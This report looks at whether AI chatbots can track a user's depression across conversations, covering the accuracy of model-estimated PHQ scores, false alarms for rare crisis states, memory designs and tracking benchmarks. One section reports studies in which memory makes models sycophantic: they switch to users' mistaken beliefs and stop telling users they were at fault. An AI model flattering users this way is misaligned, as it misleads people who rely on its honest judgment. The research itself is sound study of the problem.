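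An average error of four points is still large for an individual. If the model estimated Hanna's score at 12, her true score could easily be 8 or 16. The model's estimates are also biased towards the middle of the scale. It put only 40% of users with severe depression in the severe band, and only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the minimal band. Most mistakes were off by one band, but a tracker with this bias would tend to understate how ill the most seriously depressed users are.

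Some of the error comes from sources other than the model. Tieleman and colleagues had a second language model look for contradictions between transcript and questionnaire, such as a user reporting no sleep problems on the questionnaire but describing them in the chat. It found contradictions that cast doubt on the overall score in 10.1% of the 750 transcripts it checked, and in a third of the transcripts from users with minimal scores. Another 7.1% of users had given the same answer to every question, so they may have clicked through without reading. The questionnaire also covers the two weeks before the chats began, so some users' symptoms may have changed by the time they wrote.

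Estimates based on conversations with a general-purpose chatbot would probably be less accurate. The model used a week of conversation, typically 80 messages, from people who had come to talk about their mental health. About four in five of them scored 10 or more. In the test group, 91% of the people the model flagged as above this cutoff were above it, but flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time. The model also wrongly flagged 36% of the people below the cutoff. If it made errors at the same rates on a chatbot where only one user in ten scored 10 or more, about 22% of the people it flagged would be above the cutoff. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people. All the researchers work for Slingshot AI and hold equity in it, and they say the model needs further validation before it could be used to trigger alerts.

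The choice of model and the wording of the question may matter even more than Tieleman and colleagues' results suggest. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with various instructions, answer formats and scoring rules, and applied them all to the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between the people interviewed. Half of the raters flagged one participant as depressed even though that person's PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the cutoff.

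Two models whose accuracy looks similarly good can flag very different numbers of people. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people, 30 of whom were above the cutoff, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 real cases, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. AUC measures only whether a system ranks people in the right order. A system that adds six points to everyone's score keeps the same AUC but flags far more people.

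Some of the influences Lin found have nothing to do with depression. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. The models also gave consistent answers across the eight symptoms whether or not they were right, presumably because a model can form one overall impression and apply it to every item. Their scores tracked post-traumatic stress about as closely as depression, but the two were so strongly linked in this group that it is hard to tell which one the scores reflected.

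Lin used questionnaire scores from 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold. This raised accuracy on the other participants from about 60% to 75% and lowered the chance that two raters disagreed about a person from 40% to 20%. The raters still disagreed about which people to flag, but no longer about how many.

Lin tested only open models with up to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and did not let them reason in writing before answering. The larger models ranked people better, and today's leading models may well be more consistent, but it would be unwise to assume that the problem has disappeared. A provider that wanted to score its users' chats could easily check its system by asking a few dozen users to fill in a PHQ-9 and comparing its scores with their answers. It would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the model or the wording,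 since Lin found that either can shift the scores.

### Rare states and false alarms

Depression is common, but the states that worry providers most are rare in any given week. OpenAI's weekly shares of users, given earlier, were 0.15% for suicidal planning, 0.15% for emotional attachment and 0.07% for psychosis or mania. According to estimates OpenAI published in October 2025, about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% contained signs of heightened attachment and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added together.

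These still seem to be the most recent public figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, contains no new ones, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure in August. The number of users has since grown to more than one billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.15% share has not changed, over 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

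As the earlier example showed, most alarms for such a rare state can be false. Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. The chance that a flagged person is a real case also depends on the prevalence, which is how common the state is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

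For the hypothetical classifier described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the formula gives about 12% at a prevalence of 0.15%. For psychosis or mania, at 0.07%, the same detector would be right in only 6% of its alarms. Specificity has by far the larger effect, as the figures for suicidal planning show:

| Specificity | Correct alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
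|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

Perfect sensitivity would raise the 12% in the first row only to 13%.

False alarms also accumulate over time. If the errors are independent, a user who is never suicidal but has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week has a 41% chance of at least one in a year. The errors are probably not independent, because the same people would get false alarms repeatedly. A crime novelist might trigger the detector every week, while someone who asks only for recipes might never trigger it.

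If we again assume independent errors, a second detector with the same error rates, run only on the flagged users, would be right in 92% of its alarms, because 12% of those users are already real cases. The two detectors together would find only 81% of all real cases. But two language models reading the same ambiguous message are likely to make the same mistake. When Lin had pairs of raters each pick out the same number of people, the raters disagreed with each other on 18% of participants but with the questionnaire on 24%, which suggests that they shared some errors. New information, for example from asking the user directly, would help more than a second reading of the same text.

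False alarms also distort prevalence estimates. The hypothetical detector would flag 1.13% of users when the true share was 0.15%, so a company that counted flags would overestimate the share more than sevenfold. It could correct for the false alarms, but only if it knew the specificity very precisely. If the real specificity were 99.1% and the company believed it was 99%, its corrected estimate would be 0.04% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own detectors in its announcement and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

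Tests of deployed crisis alerts also raise doubts about how reliably they detect high risk. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions, is supposed to direct people at high risk to a crisis line. Researchers found that its alerts failed to appear in some higher-risk scenarios and sometimes appeared in lower-risk ones (Becker's Behavioral Health, *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*).

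The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which can notify parents, using more than a dozen accounts. Conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often led to late alerts or none, and alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active. If so, a single worrying conversation may not have been enough to trigger one.

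### What the text leaves out

A better detector would still be limited by what people choose to write. They usually open a chatbot because they need something, so Hanna's messages will describe the fight with her ex-partner and leave out the pleasant lunch she had the same day.

Most conversations contain nothing about the user's feelings. Only 2.9% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's study were affective, and OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found no affective cues in the vast majority of the ChatGPT conversations they examined. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations in which users became delusional, cites a survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. These findings are compatible because the 24% is a share of people, not of conversations. Someone who has forty conversations about spreadsheets and one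 about a panic attack belongs in the 24%, but only one of her forty-one conversations is affective. If she never mentions the panic attack, a model can't learn about it from the spreadsheet conversations.

It may also be unclear whom a message is about. OpenAI says one reason people turn to AI is to support someone they care about. If Hanna asks what to do when a person stops eating and talks about being a burden, she may be worried about her sister, or she may be describing herself in a way that feels safer. Fiction causes a similar problem. A novelist's suicidal character may say what a suicidal user would say, and some users write about themselves through a character. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often ambiguous, so its tests include stories, research questions and indirect expressions of distress.

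Recent tests suggest that models have more trouble with ambiguous signs of distress than with obvious ones. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, and it tested six major models on these and on a separate set about eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear-cut cases. The research organisation Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Both tests graded the models' replies, so a poor result could mean that a model missed the danger or that it detected the danger but responded badly.

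Finally, people conceal distress, though not always from the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents and best friend had not known how much she was suffering, and her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. NPR reports that months later, the friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had confided in ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist named Harry. For someone like her, the chats may be a far better record of her state than anything her therapist had. Another user might tell a therapist everything and ask the chatbot only for help with a cover letter. From the text alone, a tracker cannot reliably distinguish a calm user who is well from one who is confiding in someone else.

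## How information passes from one conversation to the next

By the fifth month Hanna may have written thousands of messages, but the model starts each new conversation with only the text that software puts into its input. Memory features supply some information from earlier conversations, usually in three steps, which *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes as extraction, retrieval and formatting. Software writes short notes from a conversation, later picks out the notes that seem relevant, and inserts them into the model's input. Each step can lose or distort information, and a tracker that receives only the inserted notes can't detect what is missing.

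### Stored facts

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of separate facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the feature added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it to research. ChatGPT had made 96% of the entries without an explicit request. About half (52%) contained psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded a desire or goal and only 14% recorded an emotion. That is about 150 entries recording emotions among the 65 people who had any saved memories, or roughly two per person.

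This fits OpenAI's policy, which favours lasting details over short-lived ones. That suits an assistant that plans trips, but a tracker needs the short-lived details. Hanna's list might record that she is separating from her partner and wants to sleep better. It would look much the same in the third month as in the fifth, so a tracker that relied on it would tend to find no change. It is hard to predict whether the list would include her symptoms. OpenAI's policy is not to store health information unless the user asks, yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants.

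A stored fact can also become outdated. *MEMAUDIT* (2026), a method for testing what memory systems write down, therefore counts "tombstones" as useful information, which are notes that an earlier fact, such as an old address, is no longer true. Without them, a system can fill its limited space with facts and still give a wrong answer about the present.

People don't always say when something has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bike rides. Recovery probably often goes unmentioned too. If Hanna's list includes trouble sleeping, she may never write that she now sleeps well, only that she has started running before work.

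Chao and colleagues built 400 such scenarios and hid them in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly. When the old and new statements concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it identified 92% of outdated facts if asked directly. But if the question was worded as though the outdated fact were still true, it corrected the mistake only 30% of the time.

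Most of the memory products that Chao and colleagues tested did far worse, though all ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. When new information contradicted an old entry, the best product often retrieved that entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that decides, whenever it stores something new, which old entries are no longer valid. With the same small model, it raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Better software therefore seems able to fix much of the problem, even without a better model.

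Explicit updates are easier to handle. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a memory system that tracked time answered 98.5% of 130 questions about ordinary changes correctly, compared with 61.5% for a basic search. In that test, the latest statement always reflected a real change. The paper treats cases where it may not as a separate problem, but that is the main problem with moods. If Hanna is cheerful one evening in March, a system that always uses her latest message will record that she has recovered when she hasn't.

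### Summaries that change over time

OpenAI has since moved from storing separate facts towards keeping a summary that software rewrites in the background, a process it calls dreaming. The version released in June 2026 is supposed to account for passing time, so that a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. In OpenAI's internal tests, accuracy on questions that depend on elapsed time rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 version, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

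An up-to-date summary can still mislead an assistant that is tracking how a user is doing. Suppose Hanna's five months run from January to May, so her worst score, 13, falls in March. The summary might read "was depressed in March" and leave out that she felt better by May. If she then has one bad evening in May, the assistant has only two records, both bad, and may conclude that she has been depressed for two months. Without the date, the note would be even more misleading, because her depression in March would look current.

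The software can also make the opposite error by replacing the March note with "is feeling better". That summary is accurate, but it no longer shows how bad March was, or that she was slightly better in January than she is now. Developers who want to give the model the most current context have a reason to discard the old values needed to calculate a trend.

A tracker would need a series of dated, unaltered entries, perhaps one a month, covering the same few subjects each time. Consumer products are designed for a different purpose. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's summary page sorts its contents into categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the page may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary.

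### Search over old chats

Another design is to search the original conversations when needed instead of keeping notes. Claude worked this way in 2025. According to the software developer Simon Willison, each chat began with no information from earlier ones, and Claude searched those only when the user prompted it to. Claude can now also carry remembered context into new chats.

Search preserves Hanna's own words, including details that a summary would drop, but it returns only some of her messages. If she writes "can't sleep again", a search for similar messages will find other sleepless nights and skip the evenings when she slept well and talked about recipes. Suppose she complained about sleep in twelve chats in March and three in May. A search for the five closest matches might return five from March or a mixture from both months. Either way, the model would receive five complaints with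 no sign of the fall from twelve to three, and would probably overestimate how constant the problem is.

The assistant also has to decide to search. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer. It can give a good answer to a message such as "slept badly, what should I cook?" without any history.

### Notes made only for safety

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, the memory design closest to tracking a user's condition. These are short, factual notes on earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations, and they are meant to let ChatGPT recognise danger that is spread across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.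 It does not intend them as general memory or for personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

OpenAI tested the system on difficult simulated cases where the risk became clear only over several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

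OpenAI ran all of these tests internally and doesn't give the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The lower factuality score also matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations where the model can't check it.

Safety summaries are for detecting acute risk, and OpenAI does not present them as a measure of gradual improvement or decline. Hanna never approaches a crisis, so there would probably be no summary about her. If someone did have a crisis, the summary would cover the dangerous period but not the ordinary weeks before and after it. Once the summary expired, the model would no longer have a record of the danger, and the absence of a warning would not mean that the person had recovered.

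Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not turn off these uses of context, and they can also apply in temporary chats, which otherwise leave no memories.

### What models make of a long real history

Most tests of memory use invented people, but *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten real people's conversations with an AI companion. The conversations were released with the users' consent and reworded to protect their identities. They contain 27,218 messages in total and span 36 to 120 days per person. The two most active users account for 73% of the messages, so the results depend heavily on them.

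In a random sample, only 3.4% of users' messages needed something from outside the current thread to be answered well. In those cases, the furthest message needed was typically 2,157 messages back. For requests that pointed outside the thread, a keyword search put a needed message among its top five results 25% of the time, while taking the most recent messages found one 2% of the time.

Models were also poor at judging when earlier messages mattered. A detector that read a message and the three before it had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. When Behnam and colleagues labelled the same ten earlier messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", the share of replies that drew on them rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. The share also rose for messages that a model could answer well without any history.

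The 3.4% figure measures only what is needed to reply to a message, and tracking outcomes over time requires more. Hanna's remark that she slept badly is easy to answer on its own, but it is also another observation about her sleep. A system that looks at past conversations only when a reply requires them could answer every message well and still miss a trend in her sleep.

Giving the model the full history may not solve this, even though all ten histories fit within a million tokens. Behnam and colleagues had three AI agents read each person's full history and describe how the person thinks, feels and makes decisions. The agents recovered 86–89% of what the reference descriptions contained, but for every ten correct entries, they added seven or eight that the references did not support. Some of these additions may be true, because a model also drafted the references before people reviewed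 them. Still, a tracker that attributes unsupported traits to a person could just as easily report a decline that did not happen.

The benchmark has no questionnaire scores or other outcomes, so it can't show whether a model would notice that one of the ten was getting worse. Two earlier benchmarks that Behnam and colleagues summarise come somewhat closer to testing this, although both use generated conversations. In ANCHOR, recall of the user's state was near chance with every type of memory tested. In HorizonBench, where users' preferences change over time, all 25 models disproportionately chose the earlier preference. If models treat moods in the same way, they will be late to notice both decline and recovery.

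### Whether memory increases sycophancy

A model that tracks how a user is doing sometimes has to disagree with the user's own account. Suppose Hanna writes in March that she has felt much calmer since she stopped seeing her friends. An assistant that remembered their conversations from January could point out that she enjoyed her evenings with friends then and was sleeping better. But several studies suggest that memory can make models less willing to disagree.

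In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history. A model judged whether the replies told the user that they had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile, a condensed description of the user, increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

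Bensal and colleagues looked for the mechanism. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on which that belief pointed to the wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had been right without any history switched to the user's error. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
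|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are commercial memory systems. Passing on the full conversation did much less damage than passing on notes on it, probably because the notes kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or argued back (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake. In Hanna's case, the system might store that her friends exhaust her and omit the assistant's suggestion that she was tired because she wasn't sleeping. Bensal and colleagues found that including the assistant's side in the notes, or summarising the whole exchange, reduced the problem.

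*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for memory-induced sycophancy and found a median failure rate of 97%. This was a stress test, so the rate doesn't estimate everyday behaviour. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and a model failed a case if any one of three replies was sycophantic. Removing the memories reduced failures substantially, so memory was part of the cause.

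Their attempted remedy was to pass on only memories very similar to the current question. This cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A tracker with such a strict filter would be less biased by Hanna's beliefs, but it would rarely use memories about her that could help.

### What providers can see across conversations

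The provider has at least the conversations Hanna hasn't deleted, and could in principle follow her account over time. Companies do this when they enforce their rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff who review flagged accounts consider relevant patterns of behaviour over time. Research on ordinary users is more restricted, partly because linking their conversations raises questions of consent and surveillance.

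Anthropic's large studies use a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one. The software groups similar answers, drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and reports a description and a count for each remaining group. The tool never shows anyone the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each study draws its own random sample from its own period, and that the company would have to revisit its privacy analysis if it supported longitudinal research. So if one of Hanna's chats from March and another from May both entered a sample, the results would not show that they came from the same person. The tool can count accounts, so the obstacle seems to be the privacy design rather than a lack of data.

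The same limits applied when Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers use the tool. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May of that year. They chose their own questions and could publish unfavourable findings. They received descriptions of groups of conversations and the share of conversations in each group, but they could not read the raw conversations or follow a user across conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed.

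Privacy also made errors harder to find, because the researchers could not read the conversations to check Claude's answers. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead. But people use chatbots differently there, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading answers. It also warns that Claude will give an answer about every conversation, even one with almost no evidence, unless the question allows for "nothing notable". A provider that asked whether each user seemed to be getting worse would need to include that option too.

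The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, Claude's warmth and users' positive feelings tend to appear in the same conversations. Anthropic notes that its original validation of the tool did not cover judgments of users' emotions. The study's design also cannot show how users felt a week later.

### Gaps that memory can't fill

Some of Hanna's history may never reach the tracker. She might delete the chats from her worst week because she finds them embarrassing, or use temporary chats, which create no memories, on bad nights. Deleting a chat also does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the tracker could be left with a single note about a bad week and none of the surrounding conversation.

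She may also have separate accounts for work and private life, or ask another company's chatbot her health questions. If she moves her late-night conversations to a different product in April, her conversations in the first one will show less distress from then on, whether or not she feels better. A product update can create a similar break. When Anthropic moved users to a new version of Claude's memory in 2026, it let them export their old memories in case Claude had forgotten something.

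The most common gaps in the record are days when the user sends no messages. Across the ten RealCompanion histories, these made up 43% of the days between people's first and last messages. One participant wrote on all 111 days, while another wrote on only 19 of 101. The record doesn't show whether someone who wrote nothing for a week spent it with friends or in bed.

If a user is less likely to write on bad days, the missing days can hide a decline altogether. Suppose Hanna has 8 bad days out of 30 in January and writes every day, so 27% of her recorded days are bad. In March she has 15 bad days but writes on only 5 of them, while still writing on all 15 better days. Only 25% of her recorded days are then bad, so the tracker would show a slight improvement even though her bad days had nearly doubled.

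## Estimating change across conversations

Suppose that no chats are missing and a tracker estimates Hanna's PHQ-9 score from each month's conversations. Subtracting one month's estimate from another's can give a poor estimate of her trend even if each monthly estimate is fairly good, because the difference contains the errors of both.

### Why good scores can give a bad trend

Let s be the standard deviation of the error in one estimate, and r the correlation between the errors in two months. Each error adds s² to the variance of the difference, and the part they share, 2rs², cancels. Taking the square root gives:

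SD of the error in the difference = s × √(2(1 − r))

If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the typical error in the difference is √2 times the error in a single estimate, as with a pair of questionnaires. If the errors are identical (r = 1), they cancel and the difference is exact.

With s = 3.3 points, the error in a difference is 4.7 points at r = 0 and 2.1 points at r = 0.8. Hanna's score rose by five points between the first month and the third. A tracker would show a fall instead about one time in seven at r = 0 and about one time in 120 at r = 0.8. To count as a reliable change, an estimated difference would have to exceed about nine points in the first case and four in the second.

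Here are two invented trackers, along with a rule that gives Hanna the same score every month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Average error in score | Average error in monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna's PHQ-9 score | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 9 | – | – |
| Tracker A | 5 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Tracker B | 10 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Always 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1.6 | 2.25 |

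Tracker A always scores Hanna three points too low, perhaps because she plays down her symptoms, but it gets every change right. Tracker B is closer to her actual scores, but it is too high one month and too low the next, so it shows her improving in the second month, when she got worse, and getting worse in the fifth, when she recovered. Always answering 11, regardless of what Hanna wrote, is more accurate than both trackers on single scores and more accurate than tracker B on change.

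A constant error cancels when we subtract one score from another, but it can still matter when we compare a score with a fixed number. Hanna's score crosses the cutoff of 10 in the second month and drops below it again in the fifth, but tracker A has her at the cutoff only in the third.

Whether errors correlate depends on where they come from. Hanna's habit of playing things down probably lasts from month to month, as does a model's tendency to score everyone too high. But if she happens to write about insomnia one month and recipes the next, the resulting errors will be mostly unrelated. If the company replaces the model between the two months, the old model's bias no longer cancels out when the months are compared.

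### LongCounsel-8: a test with known scores

To test a tracker, researchers need several conversations with the same person and a depression score for each conversation. Such data are rarely public, so Li and colleagues used simulated clients in LongCounsel-8, a dataset they released in September 2026. It contains 7,749 courses of counselling, each with five sessions that have their own preset PHQ-8 scores.

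The procedure comes from CounselArc, a dataset that Wu, Li and He (2026) introduced in *EmoTrack* and now the main part of LongCounsel-8. The procedure starts with a client profile based on a published counselling case. The five depression scores come from a separate study that measured people every three months for a year. For each score, the researchers find a real US health survey response with the same total, so that the mix of symptoms is realistic. Software then turns each symptom into behavioural cues. One language model uses these cues to play the client, and another plays the counsellor. Each session has 20 exchanges, in which the client describes everyday experiences and never mentions a score.

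Li and colleagues tested five existing methods in nine configurations. In AIDA, a language model rates 23 features of the transcript, such as symptoms and distorted thinking, and a linear formula converts the ratings into a score. In LMIQ, a language model fills in questionnaires about the client, and a second statistical model converts the answers into a score. The other three are trained to predict scores more directly from the text. Some versions of AIDA and LMIQ received all the client's earlier sessions as well as the current one, but no method received an earlier score.

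For comparison, the researchers included baselines that ignore the dialogue, such as predicting the same typical score at every session. These are some of the results on the main dataset, where "large" means a change of at least five points between neighbouring sessions:

| Method | Average error in score | Average error in change | Direction right for large changes | Drops below the cutoff detected |
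|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 3.22 | 3.22 | 76% | 25% |
| AIDA with earlier sessions | 3.25 | 2.83 | 64% | 9% |
| LMIQ | 2.98 | 3.08 | 78% | 25% |
| LMIQ with earlier sessions | 2.96 | 2.71 | 70% | 10% |
| Best text encoder | 2.59 | 3.06 | 83% | 33% |
| Best baseline without dialogue | 3.90 | 2.48 | 56% | – |

Every method estimated single scores better than the baselines, but none estimated change better than the baseline that assumes nobody changes. The best method had an error of 2.71 points in estimating change, compared with 2.48 for that baseline.

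Most of the variation in scores (77%) was between clients, so a method could estimate single scores well just by identifying which clients were generally more depressed. A hypothetical method that gave each client's average score at every session would have an error of only 1.70 points, lower than that of any real method, but would detect no change. Scores from neighbouring sessions differed by 2.48 points on average, less than the typical error in a single score.

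The errors also correlated too weakly to cancel out. If the best text encoder's errors were bell-shaped, their standard deviation, s, was about 1.25 times the average error, or about 3.3. Comparing the encoder's two error figures suggests that the correlation, r, was only about 0.3.

The estimates contain some information about change, even though they lost to the no-change baseline. Without earlier sessions, LMIQ's estimated changes had a correlation of 0.39 with the true ones. If we rescaled them optimally, their typical error would be about 8% smaller than the baseline's. This gain is small but consistent with the results on direction. Without earlier sessions, the methods got the direction of large changes right in 72–83% of cases, compared with 56% for the best baseline. They can therefore help someone tell whether a large change was good or bad, but they would be wrong about one time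 in five.

Crossings of the cutoff were much harder to detect. On the main dataset, no method detected more than 30% of rises to 10 or above, or more than 33% of drops below it. On the dataset that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote, the best detection rate was 40%. To detect a crossing, a method must put both sessions on the correct side of the cutoff. Two-thirds of these sessions were within three points of it, and the methods put those on the correct side only 53–64% of the time. If a method is right 60% of the time for each session and its errors are unrelated, it will get both right 36% of the time. Hanna's two crossings, from 8 to 11 and from 12 to 9, also involve only scores within three points of the cutoff.

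Hanna's five months as a whole would also be difficult to classify. Li and colleagues call a course fluctuating if the first and last scores differ by less than five points but the scores in between span at least five. Her course fits this definition because it begins at 8, peaks at 13 and ends at 9. The methods correctly identified at most 48% of fluctuating courses on the main dataset and 54% on the dataset by GPT-5.6 Luna.

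Three of the configurations also scored individual symptoms, and none of them beat the no-change baseline on those scores either. Two of them got the direction of a symptom's change right less than 40% of the time, mainly because they left most symptom scores unchanged. So even if such a tracker correctly showed that Hanna was getting worse, it might not show whether her sleep or her appetite had changed.

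### How earlier sessions flatten the trend

In LongCounsel-8, giving trackers the earlier conversations as well reduced their average error in estimating change but made them worse at telling improvement from decline.

The error fell mainly because the estimated changes shrank. Adding earlier sessions reduced the standard deviation of AIDA's estimated changes from 3.4 to 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the true changes. The estimates' correlation with the true changes also fell, from 0.31 to 0.23. Since most true changes are small, a method can lower its average error by predicting small changes for everyone.

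Improvements shrank more than declines. These are the average changes that the two methods estimated when a client's score had changed by a large amount, about seven points in the case of improvements:

| | Large improvement | Large decline |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA | −2.3 | +2.0 |
| AIDA with earlier sessions | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| LMIQ | −3.4 | +3.1 |
| LMIQ with earlier sessions | −1.2 | +1.7 |

Even without earlier sessions, the methods' estimates captured at most half of a large improvement. When earlier sessions were included, AIDA's estimates captured almost none of it. The share of large improvements that AIDA classified correctly fell from 77.6% to 58.7%, while the share for declines fell only from 74.6% to 70.8%. On the dataset by GPT-5.6 Luna, the share for improvements fell to 51.2%, but the share for declines rose from 74.9% to 80.4%.

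Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms from earlier sessions keep the estimate high after the client has improved. If Hanna described sleepless nights in the third month and says little about sleep in the fifth, the combined text still contains the sleepless nights. When someone gets worse, the new symptoms appear in the latest session and correctly raise the estimate. Such a tracker would probably detect Hanna's rise to 13 but miss much of her recovery. It would make users in general look ill for longer than they are.

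Wu and colleagues found a related effect in their own method, EmoTrack, which can use information from the previous session through a separate memory component. On CounselArc, this memory reduced the average error in a single score by 3.2%. It reduced the error by 9.2% when a client's score hadn't changed since the previous session, but increased it by 2.2% when the score had changed by five points or more. Such large changes are uncommon, so this increase has little effect on the average over all sessions.

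Earlier conversations might still be useful if the tracker keeps them separate from the current one. The versions of AIDA and LMIQ that used history joined all the sessions into one text, even though the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks. A tracker that scored dated conversations separately and then compared them would be less likely to count an old symptom as a current one.

### Whether stronger models would do better

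The methods in LongCounsel-8 did not use leading models to estimate depression. According to the paper's appendix, AIDA's features came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Two of the trained methods used text encoders with at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini wrote some of the dialogues, and GPT-5.4 judged how realistic they were, but none of these models was used to track a client's depression.

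The results therefore don't show that today's leading models would fail. A strong model given all five dated sessions and asked directly about change might well avoid the simplest mistakes, such as treating an old symptom as current. But no one seems to have published such a test on LongCounsel-8.

Wu and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model that rates clinical features in 47 real clinical interviews. AIDA's average error hardly changed (2.82 points with Qwen, 2.81 with Luna), and EmoTrack's rose slightly, from 2.58 to 2.65. The better model didn't help in that role, but the test covered only single scores, and the model only supplied ratings to a simpler predictor.

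The formula for the error of a difference holds for any model that scores conversations separately. A stronger model can reduce s by reading each conversation better and raise r by being consistent, but it can't recover what the person never wrote. The simulated clients' own questionnaire answers show how much information the dialogues may lack. These clients had access to the private cues, and their answers differed from the preset changes by 0.3–0.6 points on average, while methods that had only the dialogue were off by about 3 points. LongCounsel-8 doesn't show how much of that gap is due to weak methods and how much is due to clients not mentioning their symptoms.

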